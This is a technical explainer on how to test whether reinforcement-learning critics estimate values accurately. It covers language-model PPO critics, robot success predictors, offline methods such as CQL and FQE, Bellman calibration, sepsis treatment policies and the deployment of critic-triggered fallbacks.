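| Critic | 0.500 | 0.536 | −0.500 | −0.536 |

With accurate values, training would put nearly all the blame on the text that contains the mistake, but the critic's values spread it almost evenly, with slightly more on the text that follows.

Such errors don't bias the average policy update if λ = 1 and the update uses fresh responses from the current policy. The estimate doesn't depend on which token comes next, so its error shifts the signal for every possible token equally and cancels on average. *Le Critique* notes that an imperfect critic makes the updates noisier instead. If a state's true value is p and the critic estimates V, the mean squared signal is

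p(1 − p) + (V − p)²

With p = 0.5, estimating 0.9 instead of 0.5 raises it from 0.25 to 0.41.

Li, Yan and colleagues point out that in real training the errors needn't cancel in a finite batch. They also note that PPO reuses each batch for several updates, during which a wrong advantage can change which updates the clipping rule blocks. If λ is below 1, the bias can also remain on average. At λ = 0.95, the final outcome has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% for a token 100 positions earlier, so the critic's estimates determine almost the whole signal.

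TPPO changes how the critic represents values. By Bayes' rule, each token changes the log-odds of success, log[V/(1 − V)], by

log [P(token | success) / P(token | failure)]

If V is 0.5 and the next token is four times as likely in failing responses as in successful ones, the odds go from 1:1 to 1:4 and V falls to 0.2. TPPO's critic outputs a change in log-odds for each token, adds these changes up and converts the total into a probability. Training uses only the final outcome.

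For a fixed actor, this critic got the direction right for 53.9% of the changes that exceeded their standard error, compared with 51.2% for a standard critic. Noise in the measured changes would keep even a perfect critic below 100%, but 53.9% is still low. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks nevertheless rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Better tracking may not account for all of these gains, because changing the loss function alone also improved on PPO.

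*TPPO* also reports that the signs of its advantages matched those computed from continuations 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. Part of this gain may come simply from converting the critic's output to a probability, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Without that limit, a critic can estimate a value of 1.1, which makes the advantage of a correct answer negative. Counting the estimates outside this range is a quick check on any success-or-failure critic and requires no continuations.

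### Giving the critic more to work with

A critic has to judge whether a partial answer is on the right track, which can be as hard as solving the problem. Liang and colleagues' method, πPPO, makes this easier by showing the critic two other responses to the same prompt, each labelled correct or incorrect, with one of each if possible. The actor never sees these responses, so it doesn't need them when deployed.

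The test of the critics used 128 training prompts per method and 256 continuations from each of seven positions per response. At the last position, the mean squared error between the critic's estimates and the measured success rates was about 0.05 for πPPO and 0.15 for PPO. A separate comparison at 20 positions measured how often the critic gave a higher estimate to a partial response that went on to succeed than to one that went on to fail. At the last position, πPPO's critic did so in about 94% of pairs and PPO's in 78%.

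That ranking is easier near the end, when the response may already contain its answer. The ranking also compares different responses, so it doesn't show whether the critic can rank the possible next steps from one state. The correlation between changes in the estimate and changes in the measured success rate is more relevant here. It was close to zero for PPO in the two most common kinds of reasoning step and only about 0.2 for πPPO.

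The references don't change the true value. The actor can't see them, and the model generated them independently of the response under test, so they contain no information about the random choices still to come. They must therefore help by making the value easier to work out. Because the true value is the same with or without them, the same continuations can be used to test both critics fairly.

With a 4-billion-parameter actor, πPPO averaged 50.3% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, and PPO averaged 43.5%. Removing the correct and incorrect labels reduced πPPO's average to 44.1%. With the labels, πPPO still averaged 47.8% when its critic had only 0.6 billion parameters.

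In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) have the critic write out its reasoning before it gives a value. They argue that producing a number in a single pass limits what a critic can represent. They report better value estimates, more reliable rankings and better generalisation to unfamiliar data.

### Sharing continuations between episodes

Agents that shop online or do household tasks in a text environment often reach the same state in several episodes. Some training methods, such as GiGPO, use this to compare actions without a learned critic. GiGPO compares the returns that followed different actions from the same state. However, each action's value depends on a single continuation, so a good action looks bad if the agent makes a mistake later.

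Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, introduce ConCal, which shares evidence between episodes. It groups visits that arrived in the same state from the same previous state by the same action. If n episodes contribute to a group, each visit's value becomes

own estimate × 1/(n + 1) + group average × n/(n + 1)

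Suppose three episodes pass through the same transition, two of them succeed, and success earns 10. Without discounting, the group average is 6.67. The visit that led to failure gets a value of 5 instead of 0, and the other two get 7.5 instead of 10. ConCal then passes these values back to earlier actions.

To test the action values, the researchers split the eight episodes for each task into two sets of four. They computed the values from one set, compared them with returns from the other, and then swapped the sets.

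| Measure | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared error of relative action values | 34.3% | 16.8% |
| Pairs in the right order, single continuations | 58.8% | 74.5% |
| Pairs in the right order, ConCal | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| Pairs compared | 405 | 137 |

Most of the reduction in error comes from shrinking the estimated differences between actions. When the researchers shrank the single-continuation values to the same size as ConCal's without changing their order, they recovered most of the improvement. ConCal also orders actions better, which is evidence of a benefit beyond shrinking, but the gain is only about ten more correctly ordered pairs on each benchmark, and the reference returns are noisy.

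Three training runs of ConCal gave success rates of 94.3% on ALFWorld and 79.7% on WebShop, compared with 90.9% and 73.8% for GiGPO. Matching visits and sharing their values took about 0.04 seconds per batch, while collecting the episodes took 109 seconds. The main risk is that two visits can look identical but differ in their history or in the number of steps left, which biases the shared value.

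### Success predictors for robots

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train a separate predictor that estimates, during an attempt, whether such a model will succeed. If the probability of success given the history so far is p, a prediction f has an expected Brier score of

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected Brier score is lowest when the prediction f equals the success probability p, which is the policy's value when success earns a reward of 1. The predictor with the best possible Brier score is therefore a value function.

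Their method, TDQC, leaves the robot's policy unchanged and trains a small network on complete episodes labelled as successes or failures. It minimises

Σ (f(hₜ) − f′(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

where the sum runs over all steps before the last, hₜ is the history up to step t, y is the outcome and f′ is a periodically updated copy of f. Only the last prediction learns directly from the outcome, and the earlier ones learn by bootstrapping. An early state can thus benefit from other episodes that passed through similar states, instead of taking its target from one lucky or unlucky ending. No actor learns from the predictor during this training, so there is no actor to exploit its errors.

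The researchers tested four models in simulation and on two real robot arms, averaging results over 21 splits of the tasks into training and test sets. The table shows results on unseen tasks for a recurrent network that takes the model's internal features as input. The comparison method is SAFE, an earlier failure detector with the same inputs. ROC-AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, so 50% is chance.

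| Model and setting | Brier score, SAFE | Brier score, TDQC | ROC-AUC, SAFE | ROC-AUC, TDQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.255 | 0.218 | 69.0% | 65.1% |
| OpenVLA, WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 70.0% | 70.8% |
| UniVLA, simulation | 0.162 | 0.100 | 68.1% | 64.3% |
| π₀-FAST, simulation | 0.148 | 0.163 | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| π₀-FAST, Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 56.7% | 68.4% |
| π₀, simulation | 0.172 | 0.097 | 65.0% | 82.9% |

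TDQC improved the Brier score in five of the six settings but improved ROC-AUC in only three. On the Franka arm, where half the episodes were successes, SAFE's Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 0.5 would give.

The evidence is more consistent for predictors that read only the model's action probabilities. TDQC improved both measures in all five settings where the researchers could test this. The untrained probabilities were poor predictors, partly because some uncertain actions don't affect success. For example, it may not matter whether an empty gripper opens or closes on the way to an object.

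The simulated Brier scores need careful interpretation because the researchers compared episodes at equal fractions of their length. A simulated episode stops on success and otherwise runs to the time limit, so the 90% point tends to come later in failures, and a predictor can partly identify failures by elapsed time. During a real attempt, nobody knows what fraction of it has passed. The ROC-AUC test avoids this problem by using predictions only up to the length of the shortest episode in each task.

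The predictors also don't transfer well to new settings. One trained on OpenVLA in simulation had a ROC-AUC of 53.7% and a Brier score of 0.413 on the WidowX arm.

### Critics that stay in use after training

A language model is usually deployed without its critic. The critic's errors may have slowed training or led to a worse policy, but they can't change the model's answers once its weights are fixed. To find out how good the deployed model is, the tester should measure its success rate directly.

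When a robot consults a critic while running, each new error in the critic's estimates affects the robot's behaviour. Suppose the robot abandons any attempt with an estimated chance of success below 0.3. If the estimates are 0.2 too low, it will abandon any attempt with a true chance below 0.5. The same applies to a language-model agent that keeps its critic, such as the household agent from an earlier section, which used its critic to choose among four actions at every step.

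Using a predictor to choose actions also changes the policy whose value it learned. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues sampled ten actions at each step, simulated each one and took the one with the highest predicted chance of success. On three unseen tasks, this raised OpenVLA's success rate to 55%, compared with 50% when the predictor had learned from final outcomes alone. But picking the highest prediction introduces maximisation bias, and the robot visits states that the original policy might not have reached. The tester therefore has to repeat the calibration test with the action search switched on.

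## Checking a critic when no new episodes can be run

Sometimes running a policy just to test its critic is too dangerous or too expensive. A hospital can't try an unproven treatment policy on patients, and a factory may not want to risk its machines. The tester then has only a record of states, actions and rewards from another policy, such as that of human operators or an older controller. Offline reinforcement learning trains the actor and critic entirely from such a record. The policy that produced the record is the behaviour policy, b, and the policy under test is the target policy, π.

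### Logged returns belong to another policy

Like old returns in a replay buffer, the recorded returns come from a different policy than the one the critic is meant to evaluate. If the behaviour policy earns 60 on average and the target policy would earn 80, a critic that correctly estimates 80 appears to overestimate by 20, and one that estimates 60 appears correct. More data from the behaviour policy wouldn't remove this error.

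*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) makes this comparison by averaging each critic's estimates at the starting states and treating the average logged return, −1.36, as the ground truth. One algorithm's estimates were very unstable and far above this figure, which is a good reason to distrust them. But an estimate close to −1.36 shows only that the critic predicts a return for its own policy similar to that of the policy that produced the data.

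A tester who has only logged data can still make some weaker checks. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so any higher estimate is wrong. The tester can also train a critic of the same design to value the behaviour policy, then compare its estimates with held-out logged returns. If that critic is inaccurate, the design or the training procedure probably has a problem. If it is accurate, its accuracy may not extend to actions that only the target policy would take.

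### Why critics trained offline overestimate

The actor tends to favour actions missing from the data that the critic overrates. Suppose a record contains doses 1, 2 and 3 of a drug, worth 5, 6 and 7. A critic that continues the trend will value dose 4 at 8, even if it is an overdose worth only 2. The actor then chooses dose 4, and with γ = 0.99 the target for the previous step is 0.99 × 8 = 7.92 instead of 1.98.

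When a critic is trained offline, no new experience corrects its value estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as maximisation bias with the added difficulty that the action whose value is most overestimated may not appear in the data. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the overestimation to large errors at unfamiliar actions, which build up through bootstrapping.

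In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured how large the errors can become. They trained agents on records of the simulated Hopper robot, then ran the learned policies in the simulator to get the true returns. The table shows predicted minus actual value. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the actor close to the recorded actions, and CQL is the paper's own method.

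| Hopper record | Lower of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | +3.7 million | +24,050 | +65.9 | −43.2 |
| Mixed | +15 million | +2,470 | +1,399 | −10.9 |
| Medium | +26 trillion | +885,000 | +4.3 | −7.5 |

Taking the lower of two critics' estimates often causes underestimation in agents that collect new data, but here it left errors in the millions and trillions. Adding more critics didn't reliably reduce the error either. On the medium record, it was about 438 million with four critics and 1.1 trillion with ten.

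### Deliberately cautious critics

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the critic's estimates for actions the actor prefers and raises them for recorded actions. In the version that Kumar and colleagues analyse, training minimises

α × (average Q at π's actions − average Q at recorded actions) + ½ × average squared Bellman error

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If the critic stores a separate value for every state and action, the effect on each estimate is easy to calculate. Let y be the ordinary training target. Setting the derivative for one action to zero gives

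α(π(a|s) − b(a|s)) + b(a|s)(Q(s, a) − y) = 0

and therefore

Q(s, a) = y − α[π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1].

Suppose the behaviour policy chose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the target policy chooses each half the time. With α = 0.1, CQL raises the estimate for A by 0.044 and lowers the one for B by 0.4, so the target policy's average value falls by 0.178. If every state is like this one and γ = 0.99, bootstrapping increases the underestimate to 0.178/(1 − 0.99) = 17.8.

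Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of a state never exceeds its true value, although the estimates for single actions still can. The required α depends on the amount of data in the record and on properties of the environment that the tester usually doesn't know. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work, so a negative offset found in some agents isn't guaranteed in others.

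Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, repeated the comparison on Hopper with CQL and their own method, CBOP. They compared estimates at states from the record with returns from running the learned policy. CBOP uses learned models of the environment to predict a few steps ahead and combines those predictions with the critics' estimates, giving more weight to those that are more certain. It then subtracts a margin for the remaining uncertainty. The table's scores are scaled so that an expert policy gets 100.

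| Hopper record | CQL, average difference | CBOP, average difference | CQL score | CBOP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | −61.8 | −55.8 | 79.2 | 102.6 |
| Medium-replay | −142.9 | −172.5 | 48.6 | 104.3 |
| Medium-expert | −79.7 | −114.4 | 98.7 | 111.6 |

Even the largest value of estimate minus return was negative for both CBOP and CQL on all three records. CBOP underestimated more than CQL on two of them but still learned a better policy, so the size of the underestimate did not indicate the policy's quality.

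The two papers also report very different errors for CQL on the medium record, with an average difference of −7.5 in one and −61.8 in the other. Different penalty strengths, versions of the data or test procedures could explain the gap. Because the error can vary this much, a tester can't correct a cautious critic by adding a standard amount to its estimates.

*Rainbow-DemoRL* (2026) notes that CQL tends to underestimate severely, so an agent that starts collecting new data has to bring its estimates back to the right scale before it can learn effectively. Cal-QL, a later version of CQL, limits the problem by keeping the estimates above an estimate of the behaviour policy's value. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained with a larger α in CQL lost more performance when they moved on to new data.

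Kim and Oh's method, CPQL, uses targets that follow the recorded episodes for several steps. It avoided the drop or quickly recovered from it, and its average estimate rose gradually once new data arrived. A rising estimate may still be inaccurate. In theory, CPQL's critic estimates the value of a mixture of the behaviour policy, with weight λ, and the actor, with weight 1 − λ. Comparing its estimates with returns from the actor alone would therefore test them against a different policy.

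### Why a small Bellman error proves little

The Bellman error can be calculated from recorded transitions, but it is a poor substitute for the error against realised returns because it largely hides a constant error, as the first section showed. If every estimate is too high by c, the Bellman error is only (1 − γ)c, which is 1 when c = 100 and γ = 0.99. Fujimoto and colleagues contrast this critic with one whose errors are +1 or −1 at random. The second critic's expected absolute Bellman error is also 1, because the errors at the next step average to zero, but its value errors are 100 times smaller.

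They also prove that, in general, if the average absolute Bellman error is 1 over the states and actions the target policy visits, the average absolute value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

Even this range no longer applies when data are missing. Suppose every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. Suppose also that the record contains one transition from state 1 to state 2 but no transitions out of state 2.

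| Estimate for state 1 | Estimate for state 2 | Bellman error on the record | Value error in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100 | 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0 | 99 |
| 0 | −100 | 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99 | 0 |

The first critic's value estimates are badly wrong even though they satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the recorded data, while the second critic values the recorded state correctly despite having a large Bellman error.

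To see whether this matters in practice, the researchers trained critics to value expert policies on five simulated robots. They collected the records by running increasingly noisy versions of each expert. At a noise level of 0.5, half the actions were completely random and the rest had random changes with a standard deviation of 0.5, where actions range from −1 to 1.

The table compares two ways of training a critic on HalfCheetah. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the estimates on both sides of the Bellman equation to bring them together. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) holds the next state's estimate fixed while it fits the current one. For each method, the table gives the mean squared Bellman error, and the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

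| Record | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's own actions | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| Noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimated values more accurately than residual minimisation on every noisy record for all five robots. At noise 0.5, its value error was half as large, even though its Bellman error was 1,600 times as large. When noise increased from 0.1 to 0.5, residual minimisation's Bellman error became much smaller, but its value error grew.

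The Bellman error is more informative when the data come from the target policy itself. In that case, it correlated strongly with the value error among critics trained by the same algorithm. But an offline record usually lacks some of the states and actions that the target policy would visit, and Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that any measure calculated from an incomplete record will have failure cases.

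### Reweighting the logged returns

Importance sampling estimates the target policy's return by giving more weight to logged episodes that the target policy would have been more likely to produce. For an episode with return G, the weight is the product over all steps of

π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ)

and the estimate is the average of weight × return over all logged episodes. The tester can compare it with the critic's average estimate at the starting states.

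Take the two actions from the CQL example, in a task that lasts one step. Action A returns 10 and B returns 20. The behaviour policy chooses A in 90 of 100 episodes, so the average logged return is 11. The weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B, and the estimate is

(90 × 0.556 × 10 + 10 × 5 × 20)/100 = 15

which is exactly what choosing each action half the time would earn.

The method works on average only under three conditions:

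- **Coverage.** The behaviour policy must sometimes take every action the target policy might take. Otherwise no logged episode can stand in for the missing ones.
- **Known probabilities.** The tester needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities. A computer system may have stored them, but for human operators the tester has to estimate them, and the errors multiply. If each ratio is 10% too high, the weight of a ten-step episode is 2.6 times too high.
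- **No hidden causes.** The recorded state must include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.

Even when all three conditions hold, the estimate can be very noisy. In the example, the average squared weight is 2.78 for one step, 165 for five and about 27,000 for ten. Dividing the number of recorded episodes by this figure gives roughly the number of episodes from the target policy that would be equally informative, so 27,000 ten-step episodes would be about as informative as one from the target policy. The 2.78 is 1 plus the 1.78 that sets the size of CQL's penalty, since both measure how far the target policy departs from the recorded one.

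The tester can reduce the noise by capping the ratios or by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, but both add some bias. Neither helps with an actor like TD3's, which outputs one action on a continuous scale. The record will almost never contain that exact action, so nearly every weight is zero.

### Estimating the value with a second critic

FQE avoids the weights by training a new critic for the finished policy:

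1. Freeze the actor and start a new critic Q, with a copy Q̄.
2. For each recorded transition, let the actor choose an action a′ in the next state and calculate r + γQ̄(s′, a′).
3. Fit Q to these targets while Q̄ stays fixed. Then copy Q into Q̄ and return to step 2.
4. When the estimates settle, average Q over the starting states and the actor's actions there.

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) resembles ordinary critic training, except that the actor no longer changes to exploit the new critic's errors. FQE doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities and works with deterministic actors. But the network has to generalise correctly to any of the actor's actions that are missing from the recorded data.

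Fujimoto and colleagues show that a round of fitting reduces the largest error on the recorded pairs if that error exceeds the discount factor times the largest average error at the next states and actions. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the largest error on the recorded pairs is 10. If the largest average error at the next states and actions is 8, the largest error on the recorded pairs falls to at most 0.99 × 8 = 7.92. If it is 12, the limit is 11.88 and the estimates may get worse. FQE can therefore cope with missing actions if it generalises well to them. Its training loss doesn't show whether it has generalised well, because that loss was no more closely related to the value error than the Bellman error was.

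Even separately trained critics can share a mistake, especially if both learned from the same record. In the drug example, a second network could also continue the trend and value dose 4 at 8, so the two critics would agree on a number that is 6 too high. Using different initial weights and separate halves of the data can reveal random errors, but it may not reveal this one because neither half contains dose 4.

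FQE's own error also limits how precisely it can check a critic. In the robot experiments at noise 0.5, its value error ranged from 10% on Humanoid to 30% on Ant. An estimate with 25% error can expose a critic whose values are ten times too high, but it can't confirm that a critic is accurate to within 5%. If FQE's estimate is far below the critic's, the critic needs investigating. Agreement between them is much weaker evidence about the critic's accuracy.

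Doubly robust estimators combine both approaches. They start from the model's estimate for the target policy's actions and add a weighted correction based on how wrong the model was for the recorded action. For a single step, the estimate is

(average model estimate at π's actions) + π(a|s)/b(a|s) × (observed target − model estimate for a).

The result is correct on average if either the weights or the model is correct. If both are wrong, the bias is the average product of their errors. For instance, if every weight is off by 0.1 and every model estimate by 5, the bias is 0.5.

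| Method | Correct on average if | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The weights are right and the record covers π's actions | A few episodes dominate the result |
| FQE | The network generalises correctly to π's actions | Wrong extrapolation, with no warning |
| Doubly robust | Either the weights or the model are right | Both are wrong where the record has few examples |

All three can fail if the record leaves out something that influenced both the action and the outcome.

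### Bellman calibration

The calibration plots described earlier need returns from the target policy. Without them, a tester can compare each group's average prediction with its average Bellman target instead. Van der Laan and Kallus, in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call a value function v Bellman calibrated if

v(S) = E_π[R + γv(S′) | v(S)].

Among all states with the same predicted value, the average target, meaning the reward plus the discounted next prediction, must equal that value. If the prediction is 50 and the average target is 49.5, that group's calibration error is 0.5. This condition is much easier to check than the Bellman equation in every state, because the tester only has to average over groups. Since the recorded actions come from another policy, the targets need importance weights, a model or a doubly robust combination of the two.

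The calibration error, Cal(v), is the root mean square of these gaps over the recorded states. At γ = 0.99, even a gap of 0.5 can be serious, as the paper's main bound shows:

‖v − V^π‖ ≤ √C/(1 − γ) × [Cal(v) + min_θ ‖θ(v) − V^π‖]

The double bars stand for the root mean square over the same states. The last term, the refinement error, is what would remain after the best relabelling θ of the predictions. It is large when states with very different true values share a prediction. C measures how far the target policy drifts from the recorded states, and equals 1 when it doesn't drift.

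If a critic's estimates are all 100 too high, Cal(v) is 1 and the refinement error is zero, because subtracting 100 corrects every estimate. With C = 1, the bound is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which equals the critic's error. With C = 4, the bound would be 200.

To correct a critic, van der Laan and Kallus divide the states into groups by original prediction and replace each group's value with its average Bellman target. The new values change the targets, so the process has to repeat. In the endless task that pays 1 per step, a critic that estimates 200 everywhere changes as follows:

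| Round | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 1 + 0.99 × 200 = 199 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.99 × 199 = 198.01 |
| 69 | 150 |
| 459 | 101 |

Fitting a map to realised returns takes only one pass, because those returns don't depend on the critic. The researchers recommend first fitting a curve that never falls, then using its flat parts as the groups and keeping those groups fixed through all the rounds.

The correction worked well in simulations where the critic's estimates were informative but had the wrong scale. In one, where the rewards changed after training, fitting a straight-line correction to just 100 recent transitions reduced the mean squared value error by 37%. In another, where the distortion was curved, the best correction reduced it by only about 8%.

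They also tested the method on a Hopper benchmark with eleven target policies. They trained Q-functions with FQE on 60% of the recorded episodes, fitted the correction on 20% and measured the result on the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. The table gives each error after the recommended correction as a fraction of the error before correction.

| Measure | Error after correction / error before |
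|---|---|
| Bellman calibration error, simple estimate | 0.787 |
| Bellman calibration error, bias-corrected estimate | 0.771 |
| Mean squared Bellman error | 1.002 |
| Error in the policy's estimated value | 0.978 |

Calibration error fell by more than a fifth, but the estimated policy values were only about 2% closer to the official returns. So for a reasonably well-trained critic, better Bellman calibration improved the forecasts only slightly. Linear corrections, and rising curves refitted in every round, could make the calibration measures worse.

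The check can't detect errors that cancel within a group, and neither can an ordinary calibration plot. Missing transitions are a more serious problem. If the record lacks handovers, the delivery-robot critic that fitted the first two transitions exactly has a calibration error of zero, even though all its estimates are more than 2 too high.

### Treatment policies for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The right doses change as the patient's condition changes, and large databases of intensive-care records are available, so sepsis has become a standard test case for offline reinforcement learning. The best-known early system, the AI Clinician of 2018, was trained on such records.

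Researchers often support a sepsis critic by plotting its estimates for the treatments patients received against mortality. If mortality falls as the estimate rises, the critic seems to understand which treatments work. The objection is that the critic may only recognise which patients are very ill. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of mild and severe cases, and the high dose is better for both:

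| Cases | Share given the high dose | Survival with the low dose | Survival with the high dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| Severe | 90% | 50% | 60% |

Mortality is 9.5% in mild cases and 41% in severe ones. A critic that ignores the dose and predicts each group's overall survival will estimate 90.5% and 59%, so the plot will look perfect. But the critic gives every dose the same value within each group, and the plot uses outcomes of the doctors' treatment instead of the new policy's.

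Another kind of plot shows mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose the patient received. Mortality can be lowest where the two match even if following the recommendations would increase deaths. Suppose a policy recommends the low dose for everyone in this hospital. Mortality is 14% among patients whose dose matched the recommendation and 36.5% among the others, because doctors mostly gave the high dose to severe cases. Following the policy would raise overall mortality from about 25% to 30%.

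Importance sampling and FQE avoid this mistake if the record includes severity. Both then correctly estimate that giving everyone the low dose leads to 70% survival. If the record omits severity, both estimate 86%, because the omission biases them in the same way.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) examines palliative care as a real cause of this kind. When doctors stop aggressive treatment to keep a dying patient comfortable, the record may contain only lower doses followed by death. A policy that imitates the record can learn to withhold treatment from very ill patients who might have survived. The paper reports that standard error measures miss this failure and proposes testing models with altered patient cases. It describes clinical use as "far from reality" and identifies evaluation as the main barrier.

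Some researchers score sepsis policies in a simulator instead. *Offline Deep Q Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) runs 50 simulated treatments from the starting states of patients left out of training. A policy that chose treatments at random averaged −8.27, well below both the clinician policy and the learned ones. But beating random doses is weak evidence that a policy is good, and a simulator fitted to hospital records can be biased by causes the records leave out. The study also uses a discount factor of γ = 0.7, so its values mostly reflect short-term effects. A reward ten steps ahead counts for less than 3% of its full size.

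Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) take more care over evaluation in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. Every four hours, a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight treatments from 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and a critic chooses among the eight. The researchers can calculate the exact probability of every treatment, which importance weights require. Limiting the critic to these proposals also led to fewer extreme weights than letting it choose freely.

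The evaluation does not use the critic's own estimates as evidence of the policy's value. The critic is trained towards better-than-average outcomes and is used only to rank treatments. Instead, the evaluation combines three separate FQE models with importance weights in a doubly robust estimate. Survival counted as +1 and death as −1, with γ = 0.99. On 500 held-out patients, the new policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than that of an estimated clinician policy, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. FQE alone also favoured the new policy.

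Pei and colleagues argue that this agreement is informative because the two estimates tend to fail in different ways. That is true of noisy weights and poor extrapolation, but a hidden cause would affect both estimates. The doubly robust estimate also uses the FQE models, which were trained on the same patients as the critic. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of test patients but not from the fitted models, which are held fixed.

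The size of the gain is another reason for caution. A survival scores 2 more than a death, so without discounting, a gain of 0.214 means about 10.7 more survivors per 100 patients. Mortality in the test group was 15.2%, so the policy would have to prevent about 70% of the deaths, or about 30% at the lower end of the interval. Earlier discharges could account for a little of the gain, because discounting favours them, but an effect this large from changing two kinds of dose would be remarkable.

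## What the check contributes to a decision to deploy

The accuracy a critic needs depends on how the deployed system uses its estimates. If a company ships only the actor, as is usual with language models, measured returns matter more than the offset, which is then only evidence about training. A large positive offset suggests that the actor learned from inflated estimates and may have weaknesses in situations the test rarely reached. But if thorough tests show good returns, an inaccurate critic is no reason to reject the actor.

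### Decisions that depend on the estimates

| Use of the critic | What has to be right | Effect of the same upward error everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between actions | The order of actions within a state | None |
| Triggering a fallback at a fixed level | The size of estimates near that level | Alarms come too late |
| Forecasting results during operation | The size of all estimates | Every forecast is too high |
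| Continuing to train the agent | The order of actions, now and after further updates | Training favours continuing an episode over ending it |
| Choosing between policies by their critics' scores | The difference between the scores | None if both critics share the error |

Continued training favours longer episodes because the target for a terminal step contains no estimate and therefore no error.

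Choosing between policies by their critics' predictions can lead to deploying the worse one. Suppose policy A's return is 90 and its critic predicts 110, while policy B's return is 100 and its critic predicts 103. Someone comparing only the predictions would choose A, but measuring the returns would show that B is better.

Several recent systems use a critic to trigger a fallback. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes a program that switches between a learned policy and a controller that reliably reaches the goal. The critic doesn't have to be exact, since returns fell substantially only when its estimates fluctuated a lot.

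A low estimate alone is often a poor trigger. *UniIntervene* (2026) points out that a robot arm passes through low-value states whenever it makes contact with an object or adjusts its grip. The paper's trigger therefore depends on whether the estimates have risen as expected over recent steps. A constant error in the estimates doesn't change how much they rise.

*ACRO* (2026) uses a regression to turn the critic's last eight estimates into a failure score. It sets the alarm threshold so that about one in five runs that would succeed raises an alarm. On the runs used to set the threshold, the alarm caught 76% of failures in one simulator and 85% in another. At the 76% rate, if 10 of every 100 runs would fail, the alarm would flag about 8 of them and about 18 of the 90 that would succeed.

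Whether such alarms are worthwhile depends on what happens after they go off. *RESCUE* (2026) compared the losses from acting on alarms with those from never intervening. With strong robot policies, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. A test of an alarm should therefore measure outcomes with and without the intervention it triggers.

The critic behind a trigger may also predict something other than a return. *Back on Track* (2026) uses a value that measures progress towards a goal, not a sum of discounted rewards, so comparing it with ordinary returns would produce a false offset. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a power-network controller hands over to a conventional optimiser when model uncertainty is high. At one setting, a fallback rate of 61.5% removed 88% of the gap in constraint costs. The offset wouldn't help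 to choose that setting, because the trigger depends on uncertainty, not the size of the estimates.

### Accurate forecasts of bad behaviour

A critic can accurately predict the returns of a policy that isn't good enough. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery vehicle with DDPG and tested it against three safety requirements. In a separate stress test, they started the vehicle close to an obstacle.

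| Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends at most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collides in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

A critic that predicted the returns correctly would have an offset near zero in both tests, including the one the vehicle failed. The lower success rate near the obstacle could be chance, since its standard error is about 3 percentage points. The increase in unsafe time is more worrying. The average of 15.5 steps doesn't show that the vehicle met the limit, because some missions may have gone well over 20. The tester needs the distribution across missions to find out.

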